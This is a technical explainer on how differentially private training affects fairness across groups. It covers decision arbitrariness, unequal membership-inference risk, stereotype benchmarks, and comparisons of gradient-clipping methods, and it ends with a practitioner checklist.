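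Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, measure this dependence. For a person with features x, the disagreement is twice the probability that two independently trained models make different decisions. With two possible decisions, this equals

μ(x) = 4·p_x·(1 − p_x)

where p_x is the probability that a private model makes the positive decision. Disagreement is 0 if every model makes the same decision and 1 if the decision is a coin toss. In the example with moving mistakes, it is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

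To show the effect, Kulynych and colleagues trained 5,000 logistic regression models at each of several privacy levels, using artificial data with two features and a method that adds noise to the training objective. Every model was at least 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Without privacy there is only one best model for these data, so the privacy noise caused all the disagreement between models. As ε fell, the models disagreed strongly on more of the possible inputs.

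In tests on five real datasets from finance, health care and image classification, stronger privacy always increased disagreement, both for this method and for DP-SGD. Average disagreement could also differ between demographic groups.

Under output perturbation, the probability of a positive decision for logistic regression is

p_x = Φ(θ*ᵀx / (‖x‖·σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter. In the earlier logistic example, noise flipped a prediction 1.9% of the time for group a and 39% of the time for group b, which gives a disagreement of about 0.07 for group a and 0.95 for group b. Decisions about group b are close to coin tosses.

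Kulynych and colleagues argue that this makes decisions hard to justify. The only explanation a bank could give many of the rejected applicants in group b is that the noise caused their rejection. Because the bank releases only one model, these applicants will get the same answer if they apply again with the same details. This weakens the argument that random mistakes are fairer than mistakes that always affect the same people.

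Researchers can also estimate disagreement from the private runs they use to estimate excess risk. If p̂ is the share of K runs that make the positive decision for a test record, then 4·p̂·(1 − p̂)·K/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of disagreement for that record. Five runs give only a rough value for each person, but the number of runs needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Neural networks trained without privacy also vary between seeds, so a study should compare their disagreement with that of the private models before attributing it to privacy. Discarding private models because of low accuracy can invalidate the stated privacy guarantee.

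### Unequal privacy protection

The excess risk gap compares how much private training harms each group, but it doesn't measure how much privacy protection each group gets, which may also differ. The shared (ε, δ) guarantee is only an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, so attackers may still find it easier to identify one group's training records than another's.

In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured differences in privacy risk between groups with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses a model's loss on a record to guess whether the record was in the training data. They trained many models, randomly including each audited record in about half of them, and gave the attacker a separate loss cutoff for each record. A record's privacy risk is twice the attack's accuracy, minus 1, so random guessing gives 0% and a perfect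 attack gives 100%. A group's risk is the average over its records, and the risk gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group risks.

The table gives results for ordinary training, DP-SGD, and a variant of DP-SGD that sets a lower clipping bound for groups with a larger influence on the gradient. Both private methods had ε = 10.

| Dataset | Risk gap in points: ordinary / DP-SGD / variant | Accuracy: ordinary / DP-SGD / variant |
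|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.92 / 3.54 / 2.92 | 95.9% / 94.5% / 92.6% |
| Adult income data | 0.42 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 85.0% / 84.9% / 84.9% |
| Law school data | 0.90 / 0.59 / 0.43 | 89.8% / 89.7% / 89.6% |
| Face photos (UTKFace) | 1.75 / 1.19 / 0.74 | 85.9% / 86.8% / 84.6% |

DP-SGD narrowed the risk gap on all four datasets but didn't close it. The gaps are small, especially for the tabular data. The formal guarantee doesn't ensure gaps this small, because at ε = 10 it only limits an attacker's advantage to about 99.99%.

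The method of attack can change the conclusion. When the attacker used one cutoff for every record, the risk gap for the digits was 2.45 points for ordinary training and 2.63 for DP-SGD, so private training appeared to make protection slightly less equal. With a separate cutoff for each record, the measured risks were larger, and DP-SGD had a smaller gap than ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues also found that groups with a larger influence on the gradient tended to have higher privacy risk. Some groups may therefore be worse off in two ways, since records with long gradients leak more information and also lose more influence when DP-SGD clips them. Lowering the clipping bound for a group at higher privacy risk protects its records better but makes it harder for the model to learn from them. Yang and colleagues report that their variant didn't worsen accuracy parity or demographic parity,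 although overall accuracy on the digits and faces fell by about 2 points compared with DP-SGD.

### Stereotypes in language models

For a language model, a group's excess risk could measure how much private training worsens the model's predictions of text written by or about the group. It would not show whether the model produces stereotypes. A model might predict sentences about male and female nurses equally well and still default to female nurses when it writes a story.

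*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tested this kind of bias in VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion parameters whose whole pre-training has a privacy guarantee of ε = 2. The paper compared it with two non-private models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. One set of tests checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence or to an alternative. A score of 50 means no preference, and a higher score means the model favored the stereotype more often.

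| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that depend on meaning | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, pronouns that grammar settles | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, matched sentences | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

The private model had the weakest preference for stereotypes on four of the five tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise weaken common associations between groups and stereotypes, which would explain why there was little difference when grammar alone determined the answer.

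The results were mixed when the models generated text. On one set of prompts, the difference in how favourably the models described men and women was 0.8 points for VaultGemma, 5.4 for Gemma 3 and 4.0 for Gemma 2. On another set, the difference in sentiment was 2.2 points for VaultGemma and 0.4 for each of the others, but VaultGemma's output was the least toxic.

Two other kinds of test gave little useful evidence. When the models had to predict income, reoffending or credit risk from a description of a person, they often did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions with three options, VaultGemma was right 31–36% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its answers showed no clear preference for stereotypes, but random answers wouldn't show one either.

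The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy as well as an excess risk calculation would. No version of VaultGemma trained without privacy was available, so the baselines also differ from it in size or model family. On StereoSet, VaultGemma was slightly worse at preferring a sensible sentence to an unrelated one, so some of the reduction in stereotyping may come from weaker language modeling. Tenorio and colleagues conclude that a lower preference for stereotypes in a model's probabilities doesn't reliably lead to less stereotyped output.

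### The lowest loss for the worst-off group

A developer could try to minimise the highest group loss instead of equalising excess risk across groups. This aim requires no non-private baseline, and making a better-off group worse off never helps to achieve it. Xue and Yu (2026) report in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* that Zhou and Bassily (2024) study private training methods designed for this aim.

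The two aims can favour different methods. Suppose the non-private losses are 0.20 for group a and 0.60 for group b, and a developer can choose between two private methods:

| Method | Private losses (a, b) | Excess risks (a, b) | Pairwise gap | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Better for the worst-off group | 0.45, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

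Someone comparing excess risks would choose the method that gives both groups the same excess risk. Someone who cares most about group b would choose the other method, even though group a's excess risk is larger under it. The drawback of looking only at the highest loss is that group a's loss could rise to 0.70 without changing the result. A group whose outcomes are hard for any model to predict can also dominate the decision.

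Hansen and colleagues tested this aim by comparing ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with training that minimises the loss of the worst-off group, each with and without DP-SGD. The table shows results without privacy and at ε of about 1. The gap is the difference between the best and worst subgroups.

| Task and measure | Training aim | Overall score: without / with privacy | Gap: without / with privacy |
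|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photos, accuracy | Average | 0.954 / 0.932 | 0.556 / 0.770 |
| | Worst group | 0.953 / 0.873 | 0.514 / 0.056 |
| Topic of blog posts, F1 | Average | 0.699 / 0.648 | 0.108 / 0.136 |
| | Worst group | 0.692 / 0.630 | 0.078 / 0.077 |
| Share price volatility, squared error | Average | 0.756 / 0.778 | 0.302 / 0.573 |
| | Worst group | 0.814 / 0.833 | 0.221 / 0.421 |

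(F1 combines how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right. For squared error, lower is better.)

The photo experiment is the most encouraging. Under private training, optimising for the worst-off group nearly eliminated the gap, and the private model did much better on blond men than the one trained on the average loss. Overall accuracy fell by about 6 points. Hansen and colleagues think the privacy noise acted as a regulariser, which this kind of training needs to work well.

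They report that privacy narrowed the gap on four of five datasets with this method, but the change for blog posts was only 0.001, far smaller than the variation between runs. The gap also narrowed on American product reviews, but overall F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.34 there, so the narrowing looks more like levelling down than progress.

The study also treats the gap between the best and worst groups as a measure of the philosopher John Rawls's principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Narrowing the gap is a different aim, because harming the best-off group would narrow it without helping anyone. A study that follows Rawls should therefore report the worst group's performance directly.

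### A baseline that already meets a fairness constraint

If an organisation intends to impose a fairness rule whether or not it uses privacy, a non-private model without that rule is a misleading baseline, because the organisation would never have used it. Xue and Yu instead compare a private classifier with the most accurate classifier that satisfies demographic parity to within a tolerance α. In their simulated data, the most accurate classifier without this constraint was wrong only 10.6% of the time, but its rate of positive decisions differed by 56 percentage points between the groups.

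The best constrained classifier uses a different cutoff for each group. If η is a person's probability of having the positive label and π is their group's share of the population, the cutoff for η moves from ½ to ½ + τ/(2π) for one group and ½ − τ/(2π) for the other. Here τ is the smallest adjustment that brings the disparity within α. If the groups make up 30% and 70% of the population and τ = 0.06, the cutoffs are 60% and about 46%. The system therefore has to know a person's group when it makes a decision, which may not be possible or allowed.

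Suppose the best unconstrained classifier has an error rate of 10%, the best classifier that meets a fairness constraint has 14%, and a private classifier that meets the same constraint has 17%. The private classifier's excess error is 7 points relative to the unconstrained baseline, but 4 of those points come from the fairness constraint. Relative to the constrained baseline, its excess error is 3 points.

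Excess risk can be negative with this baseline. A private classifier with an error rate of 12% that ignores the fairness rule would have an excess of −2 points, although it hasn't improved on anything the organisation could use. Xue and Yu therefore use a measure that is never negative. They take the people for whom the private and constrained classifiers make different decisions, and add up the distances between each person's η and their group's adjusted cutoff.

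They then prove an upper limit on this measure and split the limit into four parts. The setting is federated, meaning several servers hold the data, but the formulas are simplest for N records on one server. In the table, q is the number of features, β describes how smoothly the probability of a positive label varies with them, and γ is larger when fewer people are close to the cutoff. The last two columns use q = 2, β = 1, γ = 1 and N = 10,000, and ignore constants and logarithms.

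| Source of the cost | Order of magnitude | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to classify | N^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+q)) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning to classify privately | (Nε)^(−β(1+γ)/(β+q)) | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Finding the fair cutoff | N^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Finding the fair cutoff privately | (Nε)^(−(1+γ)/γ) | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 |

The losses from finding a fair cutoff look tiny because they don't include the accuracy that the organisation gives up by following the fairness rule, which is already part of the baseline. If the best unconstrained classifier already satisfies the rule, both losses disappear.

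This approach separates the harm caused by privacy from the harm caused by fairness, but gives one figure for the whole population. To find out which groups privacy harms, a study would still have to calculate the difference from the constrained baseline for each group. The results could differ from ordinary group excess risks, because the fairness rule may have raised one group's error rate and lowered another's before privacy had any effect.

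## Reducing the gap and checking that groups are better off

Most methods for reducing the excess risk gap change how DP-SGD clips gradients. Later tests have changed how the three pre-2025 methods below are judged.

| Method | Cause it targets | Change to training | Needs group labels? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSGD-F (2020) | Heavier clipping of some groups | A separate clipping bound for each group | Yes | More noise |
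| Penalty (2021) | Group differences in clipping effect and curvature | Two extra terms in the loss | Yes | Heavy computation |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt (2022) | Gradient misalignment | One scaling factor for nearly all gradients | No | More noise relative to the gradients |
| FairDP (2025) | Group differences in clipping and noise | Separate clipping and noise settings for each group | Yes | Much lower accuracy |
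| SoftAdaClip (2025) | Loss of the differences between large gradients | A smooth curve in place of a sharp cutoff | No | Sensitive to the clipping bound |
| Bounded adaptive clipping (2025) | Adaptive bounds that shrink too far | A floor under the clipping bound | No | One more setting to tune |

### Methods that use group labels

Tran and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each source of excess risk in a DP-SGD step. Esipova and colleagues describe the version in the published code, which handles two groups:

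γ₁·|(g_a − g_b)·(c − g)| + ½·γ₂·(f_a(1 − f_a) + f_b(1 − f_b))

Here g_a and g_b are the groups' average gradients, g and c are the batch's average gradient before and after clipping, f_a and f_b are the groups' average predicted probabilities, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The first penalty is the main part of the difference between the groups' clipping terms. The second stands in for the Hessian trace and takes less computation.

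The stand-in is crude because it depends on a group's average prediction. If a model confidently predicts the positive label for half of a group and the negative label for the other half, the average is 0.5 and the penalty is at its maximum, even though noise would barely affect anyone in the group. The penalty is smallest when everyone in a group gets the same confident prediction.

The privacy guarantee also needs checking, because each record affects the penalty for every other record in the batch. Clipping each gradient separately therefore no longer limits a record's total influence in the usual way.

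Esipova and colleagues tested the penalty on the Adult and Dutch census data. Accuracy figures are in percentage points.

| Data | Method | Excess risk (men, women) | Gap in loss | Accuracy cost (men, women) | Gap in accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | DP-SGD | 0.39, 0.21 | 0.17 | 10.6, 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Adult | Penalty | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.05 | 11.7, 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Dutch | DP-SGD | 0.021, 0.003 | 0.018 | 3.8, 0.4 | 3.4 |
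| Dutch | Penalty | 0.053, 0.079 | 0.026 | 1.3, −0.1 | 1.4 |

The penalty narrowed the gap in loss but widened the gap in accuracy on Adult, and did the reverse on the Dutch data. The published code couldn't handle even the small image networks in the study.

DPSGD-F, the method from Xu and colleagues, gives each group its own clipping bound. At every step, it counts the gradients in each group that exceed a starting bound C₀, adds noise to the counts, and sets

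C_a = C₀·(1 + s_a/s)

where s_a is the share of group a's gradients that exceed C₀ and s is the share for the whole batch. Suppose 10% of the gradients exceed C₀ in a group of 200 records, and 60% do in a group of 50. The share for the whole batch is 20%, so the bounds are 1.5·C₀ and 4·C₀.

The noise must match the largest bound, so DPSGD-F adds four times as much noise here as DP-SGD would at C₀. Counting the clipped gradients uses little of the privacy budget, because the counts are still useful with a lot of noise added. But the method needs a group label for every training record, which an organisation may not be allowed to collect. Esipova and colleagues also warn that groups with lower bounds may get stronger protection against real attacks.

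If clipping affected every group equally, the formula would set every group's clipping bound to 2·C₀. Some of DPSGD-F's advantage over DP-SGD at C₀ could therefore come from clipping every group less.

### Scaling all gradients together

DPSGD-Global-Adapt, from Esipova and colleagues, multiplies nearly every gradient in a batch by C₀/Z, where Z is ideally at least as large as the largest gradient norm. It clips any gradient with a norm above Z to a norm of C₀. An earlier method, DPSGD-Global, discarded those gradients, which could remove the records that were hardest to fit.

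In the earlier example, the two gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 3), and C₀ = 1. Ordinary clipping turns their average towards the first gradient. With Z = 3, global scaling gives (0.33, 0) and (0, 1), whose average has the same direction as the original. But that average has length 0.53, compared with 0.71 after ordinary clipping, and the noise is the same size in both cases.

One step of global scaling is mathematically identical to a step of DP-SGD with clipping bound Z and learning rate η·C₀/Z. Global scaling therefore avoids misalignment by using a higher clipping bound, which, as usual, means more noise relative to the gradients.

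The method adjusts Z using a noisy count of the gradients longer than τZ, where τ is a constant of 1 or slightly less. In the published experiments, Z tended to grow when more than 10% of the gradients were that long, and to shrink otherwise. A batch of 256 from the skewed digit dataset contains two or three eights, about 1% of the batch, so Z could keep shrinking even if every eight had a gradient longer than τZ.

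### Reading levels before gaps

The next table compares the methods on the skewed digits at ε = 5.90 and on the celebrity photos at ε = 2.49, using results from Esipova and colleagues. The groups are "2" and "8" for the digits, and people without and with eyeglasses for the photos.

| Data | Method | Excess risk by group | Gap in loss | Accuracy cost by group | Gap in accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
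| Digits | DP-SGD | 0.61, 2.24 | 1.63 | 8.9, 57.9 | 48.9 |
| Digits | DPSGD-F | 0.59, 1.16 | 0.56 | 8.5, 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Digits | DPSGD-Global | 0.28, 0.99 | 0.71 | 7.4, 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Digits | DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 0.29, 0.89 | 0.60 | 6.0, 18.8 | 12.8 |
| Photos | DP-SGD | 0.49, 1.10 | 0.61 | 9.3, 15.7 | 6.4 |
| Photos | DPSGD-F | 0.21, 0.73 | 0.52 | 4.0, 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Photos | DPSGD-Global | 0.10, 0.33 | 0.24 | 2.7, 7.2 | 4.5 |
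| Photos | DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 0.06, 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.6, 5.2 | 3.6 |

For the digits, DPSGD-Global-Adapt has a much lower excess risk than DPSGD-F on both "2" and "8", and a smaller gap in lost accuracy. Ranking the methods by the gap in loss would still favor DPSGD-F, which has a gap of 0.56 compared with 0.60. DPSGD-Global-Adapt's gap is slightly larger only because its excess risk is lower by 0.30 for "2" and by 0.27 for "8". The difference between the two gaps is within the margin of error, while the differences in excess risk are well outside it.

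On the photos, by contrast, DPSGD-F reduced the accuracy loss by more than 5 points for both groups compared with DP-SGD, but the gap between the groups hardly changed. A reader who looked only at the gap would think the method had almost no effect.

A little algebra shows why this happens. Suppose group b has the higher excess risk, and a new method lowers the groups' excess risks by r_a and r_b. As long as group b stays worse off,

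new gap = old gap − (r_b − r_a)

The gap depends only on the difference between the two improvements, so it can't show whether either group is better off. In the table below, three very different outcomes have the same gap, and the outcome with the largest gap leaves both groups better off than at the start.

| Outcome | R_a | R_b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Group b gains | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
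| Group a loses | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both groups lose | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both groups gain | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The first step in choosing a method is to compare each group's excess risk. If one method is at least as good for every group and better for some, it is the better choice, even if it widens the gap. The gap should influence the choice only when one method is better for some groups and worse for others.

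This comparison doesn't require a non-private baseline. When two methods share a baseline, its loss cancels:

R_a(method 1) − R_a(method 2) = private loss of group a under method 1 − private loss of group a under method 2

A developer can therefore choose between private methods using their losses on the same test records.

### A retest with tuned settings

The original experiments used one fixed set of hyperparameters for each method. On the digit and photo datasets, the learning rate was 0.1 for DPSGD-Global-Adapt and 0.01 for DP-SGD, so some of DPSGD-Global-Adapt's advantage may have come from better settings.

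Demelius and colleagues retested DPSGD-Global-Adapt against DP-SGD on the six datasets from their tuning study. When both methods used the same settings, DPSGD-Global-Adapt did better in most cases on the Adult, employment and photo data. On the rearrest data, the two methods performed mostly alike. On the digit data, DPSGD-Global-Adapt usually matched or improved overall accuracy but sometimes widened the accuracy gap.

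With each method tuned for overall accuracy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a significantly smaller accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets. On the photos, the gap was 8.0 points, compared with 9.3 for DP-SGD and 5.4 without privacy. On the digits, it was 25.6 points, compared with 36.3 for DP-SGD and 8.8 without privacy.

The digit results suggest that weak settings for DP-SGD made the original improvement look larger than it was. In the experiment by Esipova and colleagues, the accuracy gap between "2" and "8" was 62.7 points under DP-SGD and 26.5 under DPSGD-Global-Adapt. The retest found almost the same gap for DPSGD-Global-Adapt but a far smaller one for tuned DP-SGD.

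Tuning might have helped DP-SGD even more if Demelius and colleagues had tried clipping bounds above 1, since global scaling works by raising the effective bound. They conclude that DPSGD-Global-Adapt is a reasonable alternative because it rarely makes things worse, but that it does not reliably remove the disparity.

Their tables give overall accuracy and the gap but not each group's accuracy. With two groups, readers can calculate the missing figures, because the better group's accuracy equals the overall accuracy plus the gap times the other group's share. If 7% of the test photos show eyeglasses, DPSGD-Global-Adapt raised accuracy for both groups, from about 85.7% to 87.1% for people with glasses and from 95.0% to 95.1% for everyone else.

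### Adaptive bounds that shrink too far

Adaptive clipping adjusts the bound during training so that a chosen share of the gradients exceeds some multiple of it. In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, Zhao and colleagues found that this can harm the groups that are hardest to fit. As the model learns to fit the majority, most gradients become short. The bound then falls to match them, so the longer gradients of everyone else are clipped more heavily.

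In their example, a model estimates the mean of a dataset in which 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 1. The rule adjusts the bound toward the level that half of the gradients exceed. When the estimate is close to 0, only the 40% of examples with a value of 1 have long gradients, so the rule keeps lowering the bound. A very small bound moves the estimate from the mean, 0.4, to the median, 0, as in the earlier two-point example.

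Bounded adaptive clipping sets a minimum for the clipping bound, which limits the bias but doesn't necessarily remove it. In the example, the estimate settles where 0.6 times the estimate equals 0.4 times the minimum. A minimum of 0.6 gives the correct mean of 0.4, but a minimum of 0.1 gives 0.07.

The method doesn't need group labels, and it weakens the privacy guarantee only slightly. Counting the long gradients with ten times the usual noise has the same effect on privacy as lowering the noise multiplier σ by about 0.5%.

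Zhao and colleagues compared it with constant clipping, adaptive clipping without a floor, and automatic clipping, which rescales every gradient to roughly the same length. They summarise its gains in worst-class accuracy as 5 points over constant clipping, 7 over automatic clipping and more than 10 over adaptive clipping without a floor. The table shows worst-class accuracy for a small image network, averaged over ten runs. Fashion MNIST contains photos of clothing in ten equally common classes, some of which look alike.

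| Data | ε | With a floor | Constant | Automatic | Adaptive, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed digits | 1 | 70.1% | 62.6% | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Skewed digits | 2 | 78.2% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 71.5% |
| Skewed digits | 4 | 78.9% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | 48.9% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 2 | 59.4% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 35.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | 4 | 54.6% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 40.3% |

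Average accuracy across classes was also higher with the floor in five of the six cases, and only 0.1 points below constant clipping in the sixth. The worst class therefore didn't improve at the expense of the others.

The gains don't extend to every task. On the Adult and Dutch data, bounded adaptive clipping was not significantly better than constant clipping for men or women. With a larger network on Fashion MNIST at ε = 2, its advantage over constant clipping was only about half a point.

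The results also don't show that DPSGD-Global-Adapt fails with its original settings. In these experiments, the target was for half of the gradients to be more than 2.5 times as long as the bound, so adaptive clipping clipped most of them. In the original DPSGD-Global-Adapt experiments, the target was for about 10% of gradients to exceed a threshold at or slightly below Z, which keeps the bound much higher.

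Choosing the floor takes extra training runs. A fixed floor of 0.1 avoids this and usually reduces accuracy only slightly, although on Fashion MNIST at ε = 2 it lowered worst-class accuracy from 59.4% to 51.3%. When Zhao and colleagues included the privacy loss from tuning, automatic clipping did better than bounded adaptive clipping on the smallest budgets because it has fewer settings to search. On the skewed digits at a total ε of 1.7, worst-class accuracy was 52.6% with automatic clipping and 40.2% with bounded adaptive clipping. At a total ε of 2.9, bounded adaptive clipping did better, with 73.2% compared with 65.3%.

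### A smooth cutoff

SoftAdaClip also adapts the clipping bound, but multiplies each gradient by tanh(C/‖gᵢ‖) instead of min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). Gradients longer than C still differ somewhat in length after this scaling, and no scaled gradient is longer than C.

That difference is small except near the bound. Soleymani and colleagues motivate *SoftAdaClip* with two gradients of lengths 20 and 1,000, which ordinary clipping makes equal. With C = 1, their formula gives nearly equal lengths, 0.999 and 1.000. For any C, it also shortens every gradient at least slightly more than ordinary clipping does.

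The study tested the method at ε = 8 on hospital records, clinical notes and the Adult data. It reports up to 87% less disparity in loss than DP-SGD and up to 48% less than ordinary adaptive clipping. The 87% comes from a comparison in which DP-SGD identified almost no high earners. The reduction in the same setting was 16.5% relative to ordinary adaptive clipping. Smoothing with a fixed bound narrowed the gap in only 6 of 13 comparisons with DP-SGD, so the adaptive bound seems to matter more than the smooth curve.

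One result on the Adult data shows again why levels come first. With C = 0.1, SoftAdaClip roughly halved the gap in loss between younger and older people, from 43.8 to 22.2. But the loss rose from 121 to 178 for the younger group and from 165 to 197 for the older one. (These losses are sums over a batch of records, so they look much larger than the averages given elsewhere.)

Soleymani and colleagues also compare SoftAdaClip with the published results for DPSGD-Global-Adapt on Adult. SoftAdaClip had average losses of 0.532 for men and 0.364 for women, a gap of 0.168. DPSGD-Global-Adapt had losses of 0.39 and 0.18, a gap of 0.21. They suggest that SoftAdaClip may therefore be better at reducing disparities, but its loss was higher for both groups. The non-private model in the DPSGD-Global-Adapt experiment also had a gap of 0.21, so private training had not widened the gap there.

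The two sets of losses aren't strictly comparable because SoftAdaClip had a weaker privacy guarantee and its training loss gave high earners double weight. Neither this study nor the one on bounded adaptive clipping tested the other's method, so there is no direct evidence about which method is better.

### Worst-class accuracy instead of excess risk

Earlier studies of these methods reported excess risk, but Zhao and colleagues report worst-class accuracy for the digit and clothing data, and separate accuracies for men and women on the other data. Worst-class accuracy can't improve just because the model gets worse on the other classes. It is also easy to understand and doesn't require a non-private model.

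Without the non-private model's accuracy on the same class, worst-class accuracy doesn't show how much harm privacy caused. The non-private model may also confuse shirts with coats, so an accuracy of 59% on the hardest type of clothing could reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the effect of private training. Worst-class accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence or in any other class, and the worst class may differ between methods.

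For the census data, Zhao and colleagues also measured demographic parity by dividing the lowest group's rate of positive predictions by the highest group's. FairDP scored higher than the other methods but was much less accurate. A model that ignores its inputs and makes positive predictions at random would have nearly perfect demographic parity, so a high score is useful only if the model is also accurate for each group.

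### What to do about a large gap

A practitioner who has measured a large gap can work through these steps:

1. **Check the measurement.** Make sure that chance can't explain the gap, and see whether temperature scaling removes much of the gap in loss.
2. **Look at each group's baseline.** If the non-private model already works badly for a group, changing the clipping method won't fix that. The group may need more or better data.
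3. **Tune ordinary DP-SGD.** Search over the learning rate, batch size and a wide range of clipping bounds, using validation data. Select for average accuracy across groups or for the worst group, and include the search in the stated ε.
4. **Find the likely cause.** Count how many gradients in each group exceed the bound, and by how much. If clipping mainly affects the harmed group, try a higher bound. If it affects hardly anyone, a lower bound would reduce the noise. Keep these counts private or add noise to them.
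5. **Try a method that doesn't need group labels.** Bounded adaptive clipping has the best recent results on images, and a floor of 0.1 is a reasonable start if the budget for tuning is small. DPSGD-Global-Adapt is another option. Consider DPSGD-F only if using group labels in training is lawful and acceptable.
6. **Compare levels.** Give every method the same total ε and the same validation records. Reject any method that is worse for some groups than another method and better for none. Choose among the rest according to a priority set in advance, such as the lowest loss for the worst-off group.
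7. **Test the chosen model on new records.** Check its error rates and decisions for each group as well as its excess risk. If a group still falls below an acceptable minimum, the remaining options are to collect more data, accept a larger ε or not deploy the model.
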